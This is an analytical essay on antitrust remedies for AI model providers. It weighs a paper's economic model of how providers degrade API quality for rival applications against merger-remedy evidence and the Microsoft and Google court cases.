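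If the API price doubles to 0.4, rivals become more valuable customers, and the provider raises their quality to about 0.73, which closes the gap. Doubling the entry response, η, would have the same effect, because price and η are multiplied together. Anything that helps developers leave a bad supplier therefore works like a higher price, which supports the neutrality proposal's ban on switching fees. A cap on API prices would have the opposite effect, because it would give the provider less reason to serve rivals well.

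Separation would remove the provider's own application, and with it the 0.036, but it would raise rivals' quality only to about 0.56. Most of the original gap came from the low API price, since a provider with no application to protect would still not spend much on customers who pay little. If the separated application bought access on the same terms, its quality would fall from 0.72 to 0.56.

Unlike separation, a conduct rule leaves the provider with a motive to degrade rivals, so it depends on catching violations. Even perfect compliance might not help rivals much, because the provider could meet an equal-quality rule by lowering quality for its own users. Besanson does not calculate the effect of such a rule, but under the same equations, a provider with four rivals would profit most by setting quality at about 0.52 for everyone. That would raise quality by 0.02 for rivals and lower it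 by 0.20 for the provider's own users. Market shares would shift in practice, which could change these numbers.

The economic model also has only one provider. Besanson concedes that the motive weakens where developers can easily send requests to another company's AI model, and many now use software that does this. The inequality therefore applies best to a developer that has built a product around the special features of one AI model.

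### Besanson's four duties

Besanson proposes four duties for selected providers. First, they would have to give outside developers service that is not materially worse than their own applications get. Second, a provider whose assistant chooses among outside tools, such as a chatbot booking a flight, would have to keep records that an auditor could check, and could not systematically choose its own tool over a better one. Third, providers would have to offer fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, without punishing customers who also use other models. Fourth, a provider that reserves its strongest model for certain customers would have to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable need, and say what must happen before a wider release.

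Unlike the neutrality draft, this plan would bind only companies that meet four tests. Developers must depend on the company's model, the company must compete with them, switching must be costly, and discrimination must be demonstrated, for example by a measured quality gap above 0.1. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four, with gaps of 0.27 and 0.20. But those gaps were calculated with the paper's model, and nobody had systematically measured the real ones. With the values listed for Google, the paper's own formula gives a gap of at most about 0.05, which would not meet the test.

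The paper calls its calibration and welfare figures illustrative, and they can't support a choice between remedies. It puts the harm from discrimination at $35 billion to $95 billion a year, a range that mostly reflects a judgment that each affected user loses between $8 and $25.

The paper also ranks separation as a last resort because it "destroys economies of scope". This ranking is an assumption. The baseline calculation sets the term for economies of scope to zero, and the paper never compares a separated industry with one under the four duties. It also doesn't subtract the cost of monitoring, which it names as the main drawback of its own plan. The worked example gives some reason to doubt that separation would help rivals much, but that result comes from the low API price, not from economies of scope.

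### Catching violations

Hidden degradation is the hardest kind to prove. In early 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected the company had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the complaints as a question for future testing, because a capacity shortage or a change in users' requests could look the same from outside.

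An auditor could send identical requests through the provider's own application and its API at the same time of day, and repeat this for months. The comparison would be imperfect because a company's own chatbot often adds hidden instructions, search tools and stored answers that API customers don't get, and some of these are ordinary product features. Besanson would therefore tolerate a gap, possibly of 0.10 to 0.15. In the worked example, an allowance of 0.15 would cover about a third of the gap.

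Regular audits matter because customers may not complain. Windsurf protested publicly, but it was already losing its access. A startup that suspects its service has become 10% slower still depends on its supplier, and may never learn whether a competitor's service slowed too. The neutrality draft requires providers to publish their policies on price and service, which helps customers recognize a broken promise, but it does not specifically protect anyone who reports one. An agency that runs its own tests would not need a customer to come forward.

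Safety also complicates neutrality rules, since a provider may have good reasons to restrict a powerful model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about twelve partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at cybersecurity tasks than the one it sold to everyone. Under the neutrality draft, this could count as discrimination in "version availability" unless the exception for malicious activity covered it. Besanson would presume the restriction legitimate, because Anthropic published its purpose, gave access to competitors including Google and Microsoft, and promised a broader release once safeguards were ready.

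Those conditions would catch a crude pretext, such as a "safety" program that excludes only competitors. They would be less useful against a company that exaggerates a real danger and reserves its best model for its own applications for an extra six months. To judge such a case, a regulator would need its own view of how dangerous the model is, and much of the evidence would come from the company.

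### The record of merger remedies

Merger cases offer a larger body of evidence on the two kinds of remedy. In *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), the agency's staff reviewed 89 orders and studied 50 of them in depth through interviews with buyers, competitors and customers. They counted a remedy for a merger of competitors as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or soon returned to it.

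Every divestiture of a complete, ongoing business succeeded. Divestitures of selected assets, such as a factory or a product line, succeeded about 70% of the time. For AI, this suggests that selling a whole cloud business would be safer than selling a group of data centers or a model without its engineers.

FTC staff also judged all four remedies for vertical mergers to be successes, and such remedies rely mainly on conduct terms. In 2010, for example, the FTC let PepsiCo buy its two largest bottlers on condition that it restrict which employees could see the confidential plans of Dr Pepper Snapple, a rival whose drinks the bottlers also handled. Cloud companies that hold sensitive information about model developers could face a similar restriction. But four orders is a very small sample, and the FTC was evaluating its own remedies.

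The economist John Kwoka is much more critical of conduct orders. He and Diana Moss argued in a 2012 article on behavioral merger remedies that such orders require a company to act against its own interest, so it has a reason to look for loopholes, and the agency that must catch them knows less than the company does. In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2014), Kwoka compared studies of past mergers and found that prices rose more, on average, after deals cleared with conduct conditions than after deals cleared with divestitures. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that the sample was too small and the methods too weak to support that conclusion. Agencies also don't assign remedies at random, so the deals that got conduct conditions may have differed in other ways.

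Kwoka's point about incentives doesn't depend on the price data, and it applies especially to service quality in AI. The PepsiCo order concerned who could see certain documents, which an investigator can check in access records. A rule on model quality would have to cover delays, rate limits and access to new versions for thousands of customers, on systems that the provider changes every few weeks.

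## What courts have ordered, from Microsoft to Google

Since the AT&T breakup, American courts have had to choose a remedy in three government cases after finding that a technology company broke Section 2 of the Sherman Act. One case was against Microsoft and two were against Google. Only the first trial judge in the Microsoft case ordered a breakup, and an appeals court threw out that order a year later.

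### The Microsoft test

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, when Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because developers might write programs for the browser instead of Windows. Microsoft used contracts to stop computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape, and it made its own browser, Internet Explorer, hard to remove from Windows.

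In June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software, including Office and Internet Explorer. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his main finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, but it vacated the split. Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on remedies even though the two sides disputed the facts, and he had not explained how a split would restore competition. The appeals court had also rejected part of his ruling on liability, so there were fewer violations to remedy.

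The court set a test that still governs breakups. To prove a violation, a plaintiff only has to show that the conduct could reasonably have made a significant contribution to the monopoly, but a breakup requires a clearer sign of a "significant causal connection" between the conduct and the company's market power. If Microsoft would have kept its monopoly without the conduct, a breakup would take away a position it had won lawfully. The test is hardest to meet when a monopolist eliminates a young rival, because nobody can prove what the rival would have become.

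The Justice Department stopped seeking a breakup of Microsoft in September 2001 and settled two months later. The consent decree, which Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved in 2002, barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software. It also required Microsoft to let them hide Internet Explorer and to disclose the technical information that other companies' programs and servers needed to work with Windows. A technical committee of three software experts had access to Microsoft's source code and investigated complaints, but could not order changes.

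Microsoft's decree was supposed to last five years, but the company took so long to produce usable documentation for rival servers that extensions kept it in force until May 2011. Three people with experience monitoring antitrust decrees, including Microsoft's, later wrote that a company's natural incentive is to do the least it can while arguably acting in good faith. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) in one of the Google cases quotes them and notes that one of the three, Jason Nieh, was Google's own technical expert.

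Lawyers still disagree about whether the decree worked. Critics note that Windows still ran on roughly nine in ten personal computers when the decree expired, and that Netscape had disappeared years earlier. Defenders answer that Google's search engine, Firefox and Apple's iTunes all reached people through Windows, and that Microsoft might have blocked them without the decree. Both sides could be right if the decree, like the 1956 AT&T decree, helped newcomers mainly outside the market where the violation took place. But smartphones and European enforcement weakened Microsoft in the same years, so the decree may deserve only part of the credit.

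### Google search and the AI stakes

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The company had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the exclusive default. That November, the Justice Department and the states asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and its Android operating system too if other measures failed. They also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

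Anthropic objected, telling the court that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2025 the enforcers dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences in AI, and asked only for advance notice of future AI investments. Mehta refused even that because it had nothing to do with the violation. Anthropic had a financial interest in the outcome, but its objection shows that a laboratory may lose funding it cannot easily replace when an investor is forced to sell a minority stake.

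In September 2025, Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome or Android because Google had not used either one to impose the illegal restraints, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He also applied the Microsoft test strictly. As Google (2025) stressed in a later brief, Mehta had already found that the contracts contributed significantly to its monopoly, but he held that a breakup required more. Google's quality and steady innovation had also played an important part in that monopoly.

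He ordered these conduct remedies instead, for six years:

- **Contracts.** Google cannot sign exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It cannot make a phone maker install them to get its app store, or tie payments to placement for more than a year.
- **Data.** Google must share some of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine with "qualified competitors".
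- **Syndication.** Google must supply those competitors with search results and search ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own systems.

Google can still pay for default placement. Judge Mehta found that banning the payments would hurt the phone makers and browser developers that receive them, in some cases severely. A technical committee helps enforce the order, as in the Microsoft case.

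### How the search order reaches AI

Generative AI barely figured in the first trial, where no witness called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing put it at the center. Mehta included AI products in the order to stop Google from carrying its dominance in search into chatbots. But he also wrote that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte", and he kept the order mild partly because he thought AI might transform the market without his help.

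The two sides then disagreed on how to define an AI product and submitted competing drafts of the final judgment. The government's definition covered anything that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Mehta resolved the dispute in December 2025 in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The order covers only products, such as the Gemini app, for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a principal function.

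AI companies can also benefit from the order. A qualified competitor must plan to compete "in or with" the search or search advertising markets, meet security standards, and renew its certification every year. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft, and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble renewing. A chatbot developer could therefore get data from Google's search engine without running its own.

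But the order does little about vertical integration. Mehta found no legal or factual basis for a ban on self-preferencing, so Google can keep promoting Gemini at the top of its own search results. He also refused to give website publishers more say over how Google uses their content. The order mostly governs how Google distributes Gemini on other companies' devices, and it has no rule on how Google's cloud business treats rival models.

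Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want to reverse the ruling that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without a ban on these payments, Google could use its illegal gains to buy the next round of defaults (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict thrown out, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, so a decision is unlikely before 2027 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

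The parties are fighting over how to carry out the order. In October 2026, Google told Mehta that the enforcers were demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond anything he had imagined, as reported in Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The six-year judgment was then ten months old, and Mehta had already written 95 pages to settle its wording. The rules may still work, but every unclear term takes time from the court and both sides, and delay usually favors the company that has to change.

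### Google's advertising tools

The second Google case is closer to the dispute over AI because the violation arose from owning adjacent layers. When someone opens a news site, the publisher's ad server offers the empty space, an exchange auctions it, and advertisers bid through buying tools. Google owns a major ad server (DFP), exchange (AdX) and buying tool (AdWords). In an internal document, a Google employee compared this to Goldman or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

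In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. Google had tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, so publishers needed DFP to get full access to the bids in AdX. Google took 20% of each sale on AdX, which Brinkema found was more than a competitive market would allow. She rejected the claim that Google had also monopolized a market for advertisers' tools.

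The Justice Department asked for three structural remedies. Google would have to sell AdX and release the code that makes DFP's final choice among bids, so that publishers could inspect it and rivals could use it. If those steps failed to restore competition, Google would also have to sell the rest of DFP. Google called releasing the code a divestiture in disguise, because it would give away the most valuable part of the product.

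Brinkema rejected all three on September 2, 2026, and the court unsealed her reasons two weeks later. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* that she called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed". Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* that she considered a breakup too complex and noted that the government had not lined up a buyer. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit without examining the business. She also thought AI might threaten the growth of display advertising on websites, and she agreed with Google that courts do not order divestitures in tying cases.

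The judge had worried about delay during the trial. Google would almost certainly have won a pause on any sale while it appealed, whereas conduct rules could start to work within a year, according to Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup*. She also observed that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. She was concerned that the market was changing, but Digiday fairly objects that a market moving too fast for a breakup is also hard for a monitor to police.

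Her conduct remedies are more demanding than those in the search case:

| Google's practice | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Full access to AdX bids only through DFP | AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers, and both products must work with Prebid, an open-source auction tool |
| "Last Look", which let Google see rivals' best bid and beat it by a penny | Google cannot bring it back |
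| "Unified Pricing Rules", which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for other exchanges | Google must end them in DFP, and not bring them back, for all indirect sales, meaning those made through an intermediary such as an exchange |
| Publishers' data held in DFP | Publishers can export it to a rival ad server |
| AdWords sending bids to Google's own tools | AdWords cannot favor Google's tools when it bids for website display ads |

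The rules last six years, as Google proposed, rather than the fifteen the government proposed. They do not cover DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, and Brinkema rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. Accounts of the monitoring differ. Montoya describes a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee, while Kirkwood writes that Google must appoint an internal monitor.

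The Justice Department called the ruling a victory but left room to appeal the refusal of a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The department won one legal point that could matter later. Google had illegally *acquired* its monopolies in this case, whereas the companies in the Microsoft and search cases had illegally *maintained* theirs, so the department argued that the remedy had to end Google's monopolies. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Brinkema accepted that aim as proper. She still did not order a sale, so even a plaintiff who proves that a monopoly was illegally acquired cannot count on a breakup.

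### Who has to supervise the market

The Department of Justice's main practical argument was that only a breakup would spare Brinkema from becoming a "central planner" of the advertising industry. Because conduct rules leave a company's motives unchanged, she would have to keep deciding what the rules mean. The department listed ways Google could regain its old advantages while technically complying with an order. It could slow rivals' bids, send them less useful data or limit how many bids they receive. Google's own economist discussed fifteen such methods at trial and conceded that there might be others.

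Google replied that the government's only real reason for a breakup was distrust, and that the law does not allow one on that ground. It promised a monitor with access to its data and staff, and pointed out that it would face both the court's order and private lawsuits seeking billions of dollars. It also noted that the government's lead economist, Robin Lee, had conceded in testimony that a breakup would be unnecessary if conduct rules were well written and enforced. But Lee had also warned that even a comprehensive order could fail if monitoring was imperfect or slow.

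Google had the better legal argument, and Judge Brinkema agreed that courts do not impose breakups to provide certainty about a company's future incentives. But the practical problem remains, and hidden degradation poses the same problem for neutrality rules on AI models.

The department exaggerated how much trouble a breakup would save. Its own plan included conduct rules during and after the sale, and the AT&T breakup still needed twelve years of court supervision.

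### Europe's view of the same conduct

The European Commission, which has been investigating since 2021, has taken a different view of much the same conduct. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own advertising tools. Its preliminary position was that Google could end the conflicts of interest only by selling part of the business (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Kirkwood writes that the Commission has not abandoned the idea of a structural remedy.

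The Commission's case against Google rests on ordinary European competition law, not the Digital Markets Act. Competition law allows a structural remedy only if no conduct remedy would work equally well, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Brinkema's order makes the Commission's task harder because Google can now argue that the conduct rules in that order are enough. The Commission's best answer would be evidence that those rules are failing, which may take years to gather.

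### Why the breakups failed

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the American agencies' record in breaking up large technology companies at "0-3". That count includes the FTC's case against Meta, which sought to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC lost on liability in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. He therefore never considered a remedy. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the agency is appealing. Only the two Google cases show how judges now respond when the government has proved a violation and asks for a breakup.

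In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Barry Lynn, who runs the antimonopoly group Open Markets Institute, blamed the judges and called their rulings cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic, faulted the enforcers. He said they concentrated on proving the violation and never assembled the engineers they needed to rebut Google's claim that its systems were nearly impossible to separate. Lynn largely agreed, and added that the case had suffered when the Trump administration took over the Justice Department.

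Kshirsagar's explanation fits the advertising case well. Google argued in its brief that the government relied on one software engineering expert, who spent only 15 hours reviewing source code and did not look at the code connecting AdX to DFP. This is an opponent's account, and the department answered that Google's own internal studies had found a sale feasible. Still, Google's system handles 55 million bid requests per second, and a cautious judge would want strong evidence before ordering it split up.

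The explanation is less convincing for search, because better engineers could have shown how to separate Chrome from Google but not that Google used Chrome to break the law.

### What an AI case would face

A plaintiff suing an integrated AI company would first have to prove that the company holds a monopoly now, and the Meta case failed on this point. Judges rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. None of the three big cloud companies has that much, and neither did the leading model developer in the late 2025 estimate of API spending. Nvidia has the clearest monopoly, in chips, and is a more promising target, but the main proposals for separation would split cloud companies that build models.

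The plaintiff would next have to prove causation. Suppose a cloud company denied chips to a young laboratory that then failed. The plaintiff could probably show that this harmed competition, but not that the laboratory would otherwise have become a serious rival. Without that proof, a breakup is unlikely under the Microsoft test. The plaintiff would do better to challenge an acquisition or a stake, since even Google accepts that courts order divestitures when the violation is an unlawful combination of companies. Such a challenge might force a cloud company to sell its shares in a laboratory, but not a model that it built itself.

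The plaintiff would also need to prepare a detailed plan for dividing the data centers, chips and engineers before the remedies trial. Finding a buyer could be difficult because few companies can afford a large cloud business, and those that can might raise antitrust concerns. The company could instead give shares in the new business to its existing shareholders, as AT&T did in 1984.

A plaintiff who won without meeting these conditions would probably get an order like Brinkema's, with duties to interoperate, share data and stop specific kinds of favoritism. The order's reach would depend on the violation. Brinkema restricted self-preferencing because Google's favoritism toward its own tools was at issue, while Mehta refused to ban it in a case about exclusive contracts. A company that had slowed down rival models in its cloud could therefore end up with duties much like those in the neutrality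 proposal, but its competitors would not. Congress could impose those duties on every company, or separate the layers outright, without proving a violation or meeting these conditions.

The slow pace of litigation is another problem. The Justice Department filed the search case in October 2020, and Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025. At that pace, a suit filed against an AI company in early 2027 would reach final judgment in 2032, not counting any appeal.
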